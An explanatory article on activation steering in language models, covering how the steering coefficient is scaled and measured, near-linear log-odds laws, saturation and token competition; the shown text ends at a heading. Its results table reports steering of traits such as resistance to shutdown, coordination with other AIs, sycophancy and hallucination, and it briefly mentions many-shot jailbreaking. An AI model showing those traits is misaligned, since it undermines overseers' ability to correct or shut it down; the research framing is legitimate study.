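# Dose-response curves and breaking points of activation steering strength

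## What the steering coefficient is and how its effect is measured

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without retraining it. It adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing each word. Depending on the vector, this can make the text angrier or more flattering, or make the model refuse more requests. The steering coefficient (α) is the number that multiplies the vector before it is added. The effect on behavior is not proportional to α. Behavior barely changes when α is too small, and too large a value ruins the text. Researchers measure the effect by plotting a behavior or quality score against α, which gives a dose-response curve like those used in pharmacology. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that the field has many methods for finding a good vector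 but understands much less about how strongly to apply it.

### The parts of the model that matter

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that each layer of the model updates in turn. GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model used in the first coefficient experiments, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they started from, and this running total is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, h.

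Before each attention or feedforward part of a layer reads the residual stream, a normalization step rescales a copy of the vector to a standard length, leaving the stream itself unchanged. In GPT-2 that length is √1600 = 40, before some learned adjustments. Each part therefore responds to the direction of h, meaning the proportions of its components, and hardly at all to its overall size. If someone adds a very long vector to the stream, normalization scales the sum back down, which also shrinks what the model had computed from the prompt in the copy.

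After the last layer comes one more normalization. A matrix then turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p(z) = exp(ℓ_z) / Σ exp(ℓ_z′)

Here ℓ_z is the logit of token z, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding a fixed amount to one logit always multiplies that token's odds by the same factor, but the change in its probability depends on its starting probability.

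### The vector and its coefficient

To build a steering vector, a researcher usually picks one layer, records activations on examples that show a trait and on examples that lack it, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

This is the difference-of-means vector. Steering then replaces the activation at the chosen layer:

h → h + αv

A positive α steers the model toward the trait, a negative α steers it away, and α = 0 leaves it unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give the example of a "code safety" vector, which is the mean activation over safe prompts minus the mean over malicious ones.

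The examples can be very close to each other. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues took two-option questions mainly from Anthropic's existing evaluation sets and had GPT-4 generate the ones on hallucination and refusal. They fed each question to the model twice, once with "A" at the end and once with "B". Because the two versions differ by only one letter, the subtraction cancels most of what is unrelated to the trait. They averaged over 290 to 1,000 pairs per behavior. The earlier method of Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, used a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference token by token.

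A raw value of α can't be interpreted without knowing the lengths of v and h. Suppose v has length 10 and the activation h has length 60. At α = 3, the intervention adds a vector of length 30, half as long as the activation. If the two are perpendicular, their sum has length √(60² + 30²) ≈ 67, and normalization shrinks the original content to about 89% of its former size. If v had length 40, the same α would add a vector of length 120, twice as long as the activation, and the original content would shrink to less than half its former size.

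Turner and colleagues divided the length of one of their steering vectors, "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL, by the length of the activations it would be added to. The vector steered well at α = 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as those activations. They estimated that roughly 90% of the normalized residual stream at those positions then came from the steering vector and the rest from the prompt. They were surprised that the output stayed readable.

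The effect of a steering coefficient depends on which tokens the vector is added to. Turner and colleagues added it only at the first few tokens of the prompt, so the later tokens kept their own content. When they moved the addition to later positions, the steering got stronger, and when they changed the last position, the syntax reliably broke. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every token after the prompt, which is a much heavier intervention at the same α. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, added theirs only at the last token. A coefficient of 10 in one paper and 2 in another may therefore be the same dose or very different doses.

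Rescaling solves part of the problem. Panickssery and colleagues gave their vectors for different behaviors a common length, so that α = 1 would add a vector of the same length for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as for refusal. They did not equalize lengths across layers, because activations grow roughly exponentially in length from the first layer to the last and they wanted to keep the vector's natural size at each layer. They acknowledge that this could have skewed their search for the best layer, because they used the same coefficient at every layer and different layers may need different ones.

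### Kinds of measurement

The way to measure a behavior with the least compute is a forced choice. The researcher asks a question with two fixed answers and reads the probability of each answer token from the model, without generating any text. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a given statement was something they would say, and compared the logits for "Yes" and "No". They used 1,000 statements per personality trait. Someone with the trait would answer "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the other half, so a general bias toward "Yes" would not be mistaken for the trait.

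The result of a forced choice can be expressed as the probability p of one answer or as its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). When only two answers count, softmax makes the log-odds equal to the difference between the two logits. Tan and colleagues preferred this logit difference to the probability. Both always rank two models the same way, but the logit difference skips the softmax, so they expected it to vary more linearly with the activations. They measured it on 40 datasets at coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and defined steerability as the slope of the line that best fits each curve.

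The choice between the two matters. Suppose an answer starts at log-odds of −4 and each unit of α adds 2, the kind of steady response that small coefficients tend to produce.

| α | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.998 |

This is a straight line in log-odds but an S-curve in probability, which barely changes at first, rises steeply around α = 2, and then plateaus. The apparent threshold and ceiling come from converting log-odds to probability, since each equal increase in α changes the log-odds by the same amount. A plateau in log-odds, however, reflects how the model responds to steering.

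Because people mostly use language models to write text, researchers also score free text. They usually use a trait score, where a second, stronger model reads each answer and rates how strongly it shows the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 do this on a scale defined in the instructions as 0 to 10, and checked a sample of the ratings by hand. They found good agreement but warned that such ratings can shift with the wording of the instructions. The scale is also bounded, so a behavior that already rates 9 has little room to rise. A simpler method is to count words, as Turner and colleagues did when they measured how many completions contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon". With a wedding vector at α = 1 and the best layer, more than 90% did, compared with about 2% without steering.

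None of this measures the quality of the text, so researchers need a separate metric for it. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p(actual next token) over a text, and perplexity is its exponential. Both rise as the model gets worse at predicting human-written text. Turner and colleagues divided the perplexity of the steered model by that of the unsteered one. With the wedding vector, the ratio was 0.875 on sentences about weddings, an improvement, and 0.994 on other sentences, almost no change. Putting the word "weddings" in front of the text did about as well on the wedding sentences (0.890) but raised perplexity on the others by 13%.

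A coherence rating measures how the model's own output reads, which perplexity on existing text does not capture. A judge scores whether generated text is fluent and makes sense, whatever its content. Capability tests also check knowledge and reasoning. Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a broad exam, which they cut down to two options per question. Unsteered, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. At α = ±1 the average was between 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the vector, and they concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance. That conclusion is generous at the low end, because guessing scores 0.50 on such a test. The fall to 0.57, which came from subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

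### The first coefficient sweeps

Turner and colleagues chose the coefficient and layer by hand and by grid search, usually over coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers 6 to 24. Typical coefficients were between 3 and 15, but the value that worked varied considerably by vector. A conspiracy-theory vector needed α = 1, "Anger" minus "Calm" needed 10, and a vector for the intent to praise needed 15.

Large coefficients could degrade the output. At α = 100, a vector for talking constantly about weddings produced stray spaces and sentences like "This is the wedding that I'm not even thinking about anymore." At α = 1,000, a vector made from random keystrokes and rescaled to the length of the anger vector made GPT-2-XL lose its grasp of English syntax. Length alone did not explain the damage, because adding a vector in a random direction, as long as the anger vector at α = 10, shifted the output noticeably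 but left it about as coherent as before. In the researchers' experience, completions could become far more wedding-heavy before the model lost general competence, but they did not plot that loss and wrote that they did not understand when large coefficients do harm. The paper's evidence on extreme coefficients is a handful of sample texts.

Panickssery and colleagues worked on a larger scale but with a narrower range of coefficients. They tested seven behaviors, with 50 held-out questions each, on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's dialogue-trained model. They set α to −1, 0 and 1 for forced choices, and their published samples of free text use −2 and 2. The table below gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter model at layer 13. Both sides of the table use the same vector, model and coefficients, and differ only in how the effect was measured.

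| Behavior | Answer probability at α = −1 | 0 | +1 | GPT-4 rating at α = −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward (preferring a quick reward) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
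| Survival instinct (high = accepts shutdown) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Between α = −1 and α = 1, the refusal vector more than doubles the probability of the refusing answer, but the rating of free text barely changes. For the myopic reward vector, the answer probability stops rising by α = 0, while the rating still climbs from 1.65 to 4.38 at positive α, so whether the vector seems to have reached its limit depends on the measure. A plausible reason is that a forced choice depends on one token, while a written answer contains hundreds, each influenced by the vector, but the table can't confirm this. Three points are also too few to determine the shape of a curve. A few entries move in the opposite direction from the one expected. For example, adding the sycophancy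 vector lowers the probability of sycophantic answers from 0.69 to 0.62.

They tried larger coefficients but restricted the published range because both GPT-4 and human readers saw the quality of the free text decline, so their curves deliberately stop short of the breaking point. They attributed this limit to adding the vector at every token after the prompt, and suggested that steering a smaller, better-chosen set of tokens might allow larger coefficients.

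Later studies extended the sweeps, and the regions of the curve now have names. As α grows from zero, the curve starts with a near-linear region, where log-odds change in proportion to α. Saturation follows, where more steering adds little or nothing. The behavior may then decline again; Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the term "bump" for a single token's probability rising to a peak and then falling. Collapse, the loss of usable output, comes last. The usable window is the range of coefficients that change the behavior noticeably while quality stays above a stated floor. Sign reversal, a response against the intended direction, has no fixed place in this order. It can occur over part of the curve, or at any strength on particular prompts, known as anti-steerable examples, while the average still moves in the intended direction.

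## The near-linear region at small coefficients

When the steering coefficient α is small, each extra unit changes the log-odds of a behavior by about the same amount. Researchers explain this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept such as refusal or psychopathy as a direction in its activations, and detects the concept by measuring how far an activation extends along that direction. This assumption leads to a formula for the S-shaped curve of probability against α.

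### From a direction to a straight line

Bigelow and colleagues start by writing an activation as a sum of concept directions:

h = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one concept, and each β is the amount of that concept in the activation. They assume that the directions are nearly perpendicular, so adding more of one concept leaves the measured amounts of the others almost unchanged. A linear detector for a concept multiplies each component of h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant c. Its output is the log-odds that the concept is present:

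log-odds = w·h + c

Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the output becomes:

log-odds = w·(h + αv) + c = (w·h + c) + α(w·v)

The part in brackets is the log-odds without steering. With b for that part and a for w·v, the result is a straight line:

log-odds = aα + b

The prompt affects b, because b contains h, but not the slope a. The slope is steep when v is long and points the same way as the detector's weights, and zero when the two are perpendicular. If the steering vector were exactly the concept direction, a would be proportional to the square of its length. Real steering vectors only approximate that direction, so Bigelow and colleagues estimate a from data.

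Converting log-odds to probability with the standard logistic function gives the S-curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aα + b)))

(The signs in the paper's derivation change from one equation to another, but the final law agrees with this form.) The slope of the S-curve is a·p·(1−p), which peaks at a/4 when p = 0.5. At p = 0.05 the slope is only about a fifth of that peak.

In a real model, the vector passes through more layers before it reaches the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final logits as a normalized sum of three terms: the original activation h, the steering vector αv, and the later layers' response to the steering. The log-odds stay linear in α only while that response is proportional to α and normalization divides by a nearly constant length. Both conditions are plausible while αv is short compared with h. For example, adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as h increases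 the activation's length by only 0.5%.

A straight line over a short range of α is weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Tan and colleagues point out that any well-behaved function looks linear over a small enough range, whereas the hypothesis requires linearity everywhere. A line that stays straight over a wide range of α and across different prompts is stronger evidence.

### A worked example

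Suppose a model shows a behavior 5% of the time without steering, so b = log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, and suppose the slope a is 1.5.

| α | Log-odds | Odds (for : against) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.44 | 0.01 : 1 | 1% |
| 0 | −2.94 | 0.05 : 1 | 5% |
| 1 | −1.44 | 0.24 : 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 1.06 : 1 | 51% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 4.7 : 1 | 83% |
| 4 | 3.06 | 21 : 1 | 96% |

Each step multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^1.5 ≈ 4.5. The probability rises by 14 percentage points from α = 0 to α = 1, and by more than 30 in each of the next two steps. The curve crosses 50% at α = −b/a, which is 1.96 here.

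Behavior can jump near this midpoint without anything in the model breaking or switching into a different mode. With a steeper slope of 6 and the same baseline, the probability would be 5% at α = 0 and 96% at α = 1. A researcher who tested only whole-number coefficients would see a sudden switch, although the log-odds would still lie on a straight line. To distinguish a steep linear response from a real change of mode, the researcher has to test more coefficients around the midpoint and plot the log-odds.

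The same dose also has very different visible effects at different baselines. At a = 1.5, one unit of steering raises a behavior from 50% to 82%, but raises a behavior that starts at 0.1% only to 0.45%. This matters when researchers measure steering by generating text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the probabilities of a concept's tokens can change while remaining too low for those tokens to appear in samples, so a score based on generated text looks flat. A trait score can therefore stay flat at small α while the log-odds rise steadily.

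### Steering combined with examples in the prompt

Another way to change a model's behavior is to put examples of that behavior in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Bigelow and colleagues combine it with steering in one formula, based on Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal its log-odds beforehand plus a term for the strength of the evidence. They treat the examples as evidence that the model should act out a certain persona. Steering changes the starting odds, by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. With N examples in the prompt, their formula is:

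log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−k)

Here γ sets how much the examples count, and k sets how quickly the evidence from each additional example shrinks. (The paper uses α for this exponent and m for the steering coefficient.) Earlier studies of long prompts found that a model's prediction error on the nth example falls roughly as a power law, n^(−k). Adding up the contributions of N examples gives total evidence proportional to N^(1−k), whereas it would be proportional to N if every example counted equally. If k = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

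The persona answer becomes the likelier one when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the formula to zero gives γN^(1−k) = −(aα + b), and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N*(α) = [−(aα + b)/γ]^(1/(1−k))

This applies while aα + b is negative. Once it is positive, steering alone makes the persona answer the more likely one, and no examples are needed. In the 5% example, suppose for illustration that γ = 0.5 and k = 0.5. The model then needs about 35 examples to reach even odds without steering, about 8 at α = 1, and about 79 at α = −1. Steering one unit away from the persona adds more examples than steering one unit toward it removes, even though both change the log-odds by 1.5.

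Bigelow and colleagues see a safety use for this formula in many-shot jailbreaking, where an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. Near the crossover, a few more examples or a slightly different coefficient can flip the model's usual answer, and the formula gives an estimate of where that happens.

### How well the law fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the law on five persona datasets from Anthropic's model-written evaluations, covering the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, as well as moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They picked personas that models rarely adopt by default but can adopt after seeing up to 128 examples, so that the whole S-curve would be visible. They steered three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each at the layer where steering had the strongest effect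 in a preliminary test.

For each model and persona, they tried 33 coefficients from −10 to 10, with steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1, at each of 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 examples. For each combination, they sampled 100 sequences of examples, each followed by a random question, and averaged the probability of the answer that matched the persona. They then fitted the formula's four parameters, a, b, γ and k. To test its predictions, they repeatedly left out blocks of neighboring coefficients (usually three), fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing values.

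| Model | Steered layer | Correlation for held-out probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The held-out correlation was also 0.98 on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which took on the personas after only a few examples. It was 0.96 when Llama-3.1-8B had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science or music, though the response to steering had a similar shape.

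On Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found that steering changed probability roughly linearly for α between −1 and 1, and that the curve tapered off beyond it. The full S-curve, which is a straight line in log-odds, held over a wider range, about −3 to 3 for the dark-triad personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilist ones. Beyond those limits, the log-odds are no longer linear in α and the answers drift toward chance. Narcissism responded less to small coefficients than the other four personas and needed more examples to reach its crossover.

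These correlations are high partly because of the test's design. Many of the data points come from long prompts, where the probability is already close to 1 at every coefficient, and a formula with a plateau fits those points easily. Most of the held-out coefficients lie between measured ones, so the test is mainly of interpolation. The researchers also limited their main analysis to the range where behavior changes steadily in one direction, which they identified by looking at the results. There is good evidence that the log-odds are linear in that range, but the law does not predict where the range ends.

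Bigelow and colleagues report that the law fits averages better than raw data, but averaging changes the slope. If several prompts share the same a but have different baselines, each has its own S-curve with its own midpoint, and the average of those curves is flatter than any single curve. The fitted a would then understate how strongly the vector acts on each prompt.

### Evidence from theory and from longer answers

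Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a similar curve from a different starting point, a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens. They proved that the probability of the target concept follows the tanh of a transformed α. This has the same S-shape as the logistic function, because 1/(1 + e^(−x)) equals (1 + tanh(x/2))/2. The transformation depends on the prompt and need not be linear.

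In this setup, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(α·M(z)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after prompts that show the concept, minus its average after prompts that do not. The slope of the concept's log-odds with respect to α is the average M of the concept's tokens minus the average M of all other tokens, both weighted by current probability. As α grows, the weight shifts toward the tokens with the highest M in each group, so the slope changes and the curve bends. If all tokens within each group had the same M, the log-odds would be exactly linear in α.

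The curve was tested on real models with 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each coefficient, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the target concept was present. The share of completions with the concept mostly followed an S-curve. The exceptions were particular layers and concepts where punctuation marks became the most likely next tokens over part of the coefficient range.

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) contains an earlier result of the same form, a lower bound on how strongly a steered model shows a behavior. The bound is the tanh of an expression linear in α, minus an error term that grows exponentially with α, so it is useful only at small coefficients.

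Most of the data behind the straight line come from questions with one-word answers. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, extended the measurement to whole answers. For each prompt they took two prepared answers, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. They used the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the two answers as the log-odds. They tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on yes/no questions about psychopathy and open-ended prompts about power-seeking and ten other concepts.

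In one study, the response curve had three regions as the coefficient grew: a linear region, a transitional region where the trend changed, and a region where the curve flattened. The same pattern appeared when a small trained change to the model's weights was scaled up and down in place of the steering vector, so the near-linear region is not unique to adding vectors.

Xu and colleagues fitted the formula

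log-odds = (aα + β)·D(α) + b

where β depends on the prompt and D is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as steering pushes activations away from those the model normally produces. When D is close to 1, as they assume it is at small α, the formula reduces to the straight line of Bigelow and colleagues. For difference-of-means vectors it explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the measured curves. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the formula has nine adjustable numbers, six of them inside D, and so many can fit most smooth curves. Of the two findings, the linear region itself is the more solid, because it is visible in the data without the formula. The answers were also prepared in advance, so this experiment shows how steering changes a model's preference between two texts, and only indirectly what the model will write.

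### Steerability, a single number for the slope

Researchers who compare many behaviors need to reduce each curve to one number. Tan and colleagues use steerability, the slope of the least-squares line fitted to the mean logit difference as a function of α. With two possible answers, the logit difference equals the log-odds, so steerability estimates the slope a in the law above.

Their seven coefficients, from −1.5 to 1.5, are symmetric around zero. The formula for the slope therefore simplifies to:

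S = [1.5·(m(1.5) − m(−1.5)) + 1·(m(1) − m(−1)) + 0.5·(m(0.5) − m(−0.5))] / 7

Here m(α) is the mean logit difference at coefficient α. S is positive when the vector works as intended on average and negative when it does the opposite. Averaging logit differences, unlike averaging probabilities, does not flatten the slope, because the average of several straight lines is a straight line with their average slope.

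In this formula, S does not depend on the unsteered value m(0), and opposite coefficients enter only through the difference between their values. A vector that raises the logit difference by 2 per unit of α, whether α is positive or negative, therefore has the same steerability, exactly 2, as one that raises it by 4 per unit when added and has no effect when subtracted. The largest coefficients also get most of the weight. If the curve is a straight line, the pair at ±1.5 supplies 64% of S, so a curve that levels off before 1.5 gets a low score even if it is steep near zero.

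Tan and colleagues recalculated steerability over several other ranges of α and found that the overall trends stayed the same. This supports using steerability to rank behaviors, but it doesn't guarantee that ±1.5 lies inside the near-linear region for any particular vector. In one experiment in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), the effect had already saturated at |α| = 0.5. Testing that vector in steps of 0.5 would give no point inside the linear region except zero.

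A slope fitted to averages also hides differences between prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering lowered the logit difference on about a third of the prompts even though the mean rose. Some of the variation comes from the format of the question. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that the answer showing the behavior was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". The slope still depended on which option stood for the behavior, and the option with the larger slope differed between datasets.

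Finally, a slope does not determine where the S-curve sits on the α axis. This matters when researchers choose a coefficient in ordinary chat and then use it in an agent, a model that calls tools over several steps. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured full dose-response curves in both settings on six models. Earlier work had summarized the difference as a ratio, the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. The curve's midpoint moved from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 33 to 21 for one vector on Qwen2.5-7B, while the fitted plateaus hardly differed.

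The log-odds law reproduces this pattern with no change in slope. Suppose two settings both have a = 1.5, but one has a baseline of 5% and the other 1%. At α = 1, steering adds 14 percentage points in the 5% setting and 3 in the 1% setting, a ratio of 0.24. The ratio rises to 0.88 at α = 4 and 1.03 at α = 6, because the setting with the lower baseline has more room to rise. The settings differ only in b, which shifts the midpoint from 1.96 to 3.06. Pinto's curves were not exact copies of each other shifted sideways, so the law with a common slope is only an approximation there too.

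### Models and behaviors with no clear slope

For some models and behaviors there is no slope to measure. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model. They suggest that such a model may represent the trait nonlinearly or not at all, or that their method may have produced a poor vector. They did not determine which explanation is correct. Even in the models they could steer, the vector usually worked at only one layer or a few, so a test at the wrong layer would also give a flat curve.

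Tan and colleagues found that many of the behaviors in their 40 datasets had a median steerability near zero. To check whether they had steered at the wrong layer, they repeated the layer search for the least steerable behaviors, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Behaviors that were hard to steer on Llama-2-7B also tended to be hard to steer on Qwen-1.5-14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model.

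Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vectors, using 36 of these datasets on Llama-2-7B. Steering worked better when the differences from the individual example pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the trait overlapped little along the steering vector. When the differences pointed in many directions, their average represented none of them well. The behaviors that steered badly were those for which Braun found no good single direction, as the linear representation hypothesis would predict. However, the evidence is a correlation across datasets, and noisy or badly written questions could also scatter the differences.

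Too large a dose can also produce a flat line. In the saturated experiment in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, strong steering could push the model toward one answer label regardless of the question. If a vector affects only the choice of label, balancing the labels across questions cancels its effect on the average.

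## Why the effect levels off and then falls

The near-linear region ends for three reasons. A probability cannot exceed 1, so it levels off near that limit while log-odds keep rising. Tokens also compete for a fixed total of probability, so the probabilities of individual tokens peak and fall while the concept's total probability still rises. Finally, normalization limits how far a vector can turn an activation, which flattens the log-odds themselves. None of these mechanisms makes a well-aimed vector produce less of its concept. Yet when researchers rate generated text, they often see the trait score peak and then decline, and much of that decline occurs because the text becomes unreadable.

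### The ceiling on probability

Under the log-odds law of Bigelow and colleagues, the probability flattens near 100% while the log-odds keep rising. Two coefficients on the plateau can therefore give similar probabilities but respond differently to a change in the prompt. In the earlier example with a 5% baseline and a slope of 1.5, the probability is 96% at α = 4 and 99.8% at α = 6, which would look the same on most plots. If the prompt contains examples of the opposite behavior that lower the log-odds by 4, the probability drops to 28% at α = 4 but only to 89% at α = 6.

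Measures based on whole texts reach their ceiling at much lower steering strengths than measures based on single tokens. Suppose a judge model counts a text as joyful if it contains at least one joyful word, and each of 100 tokens has an independent 1% chance of being such a word. Then 63% of texts count as joyful, and at a 3% chance per token, 95% do. The curve for whole texts is almost flat by that point, although 97% of tokens are still not joyful words.

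### Competition between tokens

Softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1, so one token's probability can rise only if the probabilities of others fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) worked out what this implies for steering, using a language model simple enough for exact proofs.

The analysis divides the vocabulary into equal-sized, non-overlapping groups, one for each concept. Each prompt contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one fixed probability after prompts of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after all other prompts. The model stores one freely adjustable vector h for each prompt and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, with no further layers and no normalization. The analysis also assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the data exactly. The paper acknowledges that real prompts mix concepts and that abstract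 concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of words.

The effect of steering follows in a few steps. The logits are linear in h, so adding αv to h shifts them by α times a fixed amount per token. For a difference-of-means vector, that amount is the token's average logit after prompts with the concept minus its average logit after prompts without it. Perfect training makes each logit equal to the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant for the prompt, and softmax cancels the constants. What remains is the formula from the previous section:

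p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

M(z) measures how much more likely token z is after prompts with the concept than after the other prompts. Under these assumptions, M(z) is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and a vector steers it toward joy. Without steering, "ecstatic" has probability 0.1, "happy" 0.2 and "tired" 0.7, and their values of M are 2, 1 and −1.

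| α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "tired" (M = −1) | Both joyful words | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.91 |

The probability of "happy" goes from 0.20 to 0.35 and back to 0.21, although steering favors the word throughout. It falls because "ecstatic" grows faster. The slope of a token's probability shows exactly when this happens:

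dp(z)/dα = p(z)·(M(z) − average M)

The average here weights each token's M by its current probability. It rises with α because probability moves toward tokens with a high M. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average, then falls once the average exceeds its M. The probability of "happy" peaks at 0.356, when α = ln(14)/3 ≈ 0.88.

Theorem 3.3 in the paper shows that, in general, a token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls as α increases, unless its M is the highest or lowest in the vocabulary. Tokens with the highest M become steadily more likely, and tokens with the lowest M become steadily less likely. Off-target tokens peak at a smaller α than any target token because their M is lower, so the average M reaches it sooner. If the vocabulary also had a rare, neutral word such as "Tuesday", with M = 0, its probability would peak at α ≈ 0.22, about 3% above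 its starting value, and fall to a seventh of that starting value by α = 2.

At high strength, the words with the highest M dominate, however unlikely they were at the start. In the table, "ecstatic" begins as the least likely word and ends with nearly all the probability. The prompt does affect where a token's probability peaks, because it sets the average M at α = 0. At the same coefficient, a word can therefore be past its peak in one conversation and still rising in another.

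### The concept as a whole

Theorem 3.6 deals with the total probability F of all the tokens in a concept. Summing the slopes of the individual tokens gives:

dF/dα = F(1 − F)·(average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

If the difference in brackets were constant, the solution would be the logistic S-curve from the previous section. The factor F(1 − F) is the ceiling effect, which slows growth as F approaches 1. For the target concept, the difference is always positive because every M inside is above zero and every M outside is zero or below. The target concept therefore gains probability at every α, even when most of its tokens are past their peaks. The S-shape agrees with an earlier experiment in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024), where the change in a concept's probability was proportional to tanh(α).

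The difference in brackets is the log-odds slope from the previous section. In the three-word example it grows from 2.33 at α = 0 toward 3, so the log-odds rise slightly faster than a straight line, from −0.85 at α = 0 to 1.61, 4.29 and 7.15 at α = 1, 2 and 3. In general, the slope approaches the highest M inside the target concept minus the highest M outside it. This limit is positive, so log-odds never level off in this model. When measured log-odds level off, as they did for Xu and colleagues, the cause must be something the simplified model leaves out.

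For a non-target concept that contains no token with the highest or lowest M, the paper's formula shows that the change in average token probability approaches minus the starting value as α grows, so the probability goes to zero. The proof in the appendix reaches the same limit. In the prose, however, Taimeskhanov and colleagues incorrectly describe the concept as converging back to its unsteered value. In the "Tuesday" example, steering multiplies the word's weight by exp(0) = 1 and so leaves it unchanged, but the total weight of the vocabulary grows, so the word's share shrinks. The same thing happens at large negative α.

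Taimeskhanov and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier theory by Park, Choe and Veitch, in which steering leaves the probability of off-target concepts constant. That theory assumes that different concepts have perpendicular directions and that the steering vector is the true concept direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to these assumptions and to their own definition of concept probability. They add that in real models the probability of a concept nearly perpendicular to the steering vector may stay the same, while the probability of a concept that shares some of its representation with the target can change.

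### Tests on eleven models

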